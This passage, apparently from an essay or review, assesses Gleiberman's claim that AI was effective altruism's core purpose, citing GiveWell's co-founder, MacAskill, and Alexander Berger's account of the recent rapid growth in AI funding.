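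Gleiberman's explanation fits GiveWell much less well. She traces the movement to GiveWell and Giving What We Can, but GiveWell's co-founder spent years arguing publicly against the Singularity Institute, and he later controlled far more money than anyone in Oxford. If AI had been the whole movement's real purpose, advocates of AI work would not have had to persuade him. Gleiberman also treats committed poverty donors as "grassroots" supporters outside the core and argues that the movement is essentially what its leaders say it is, a definition that was bound to make AI look central. She does not doubt that people on both sides sincerely believed they were doing good, and her documents cannot show how strongly each founder held a belief at a given time. MacAskill says it took him a long time to accept that the far future should come first. He may have found the argument interesting in 2012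 without yet being willing to act on it.

None of these explanations accounts for how fast AI funding has grown recently. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, spent most of his career there on global health and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He half expected AI progress to slow each year, but it did not. In March 2026 he wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but it was soon on course to almost triple. Rapid progress in AI is a good explanation for recent decisions like these, but it explains much less about 2016, when the best-known AI system was a program that played Go.
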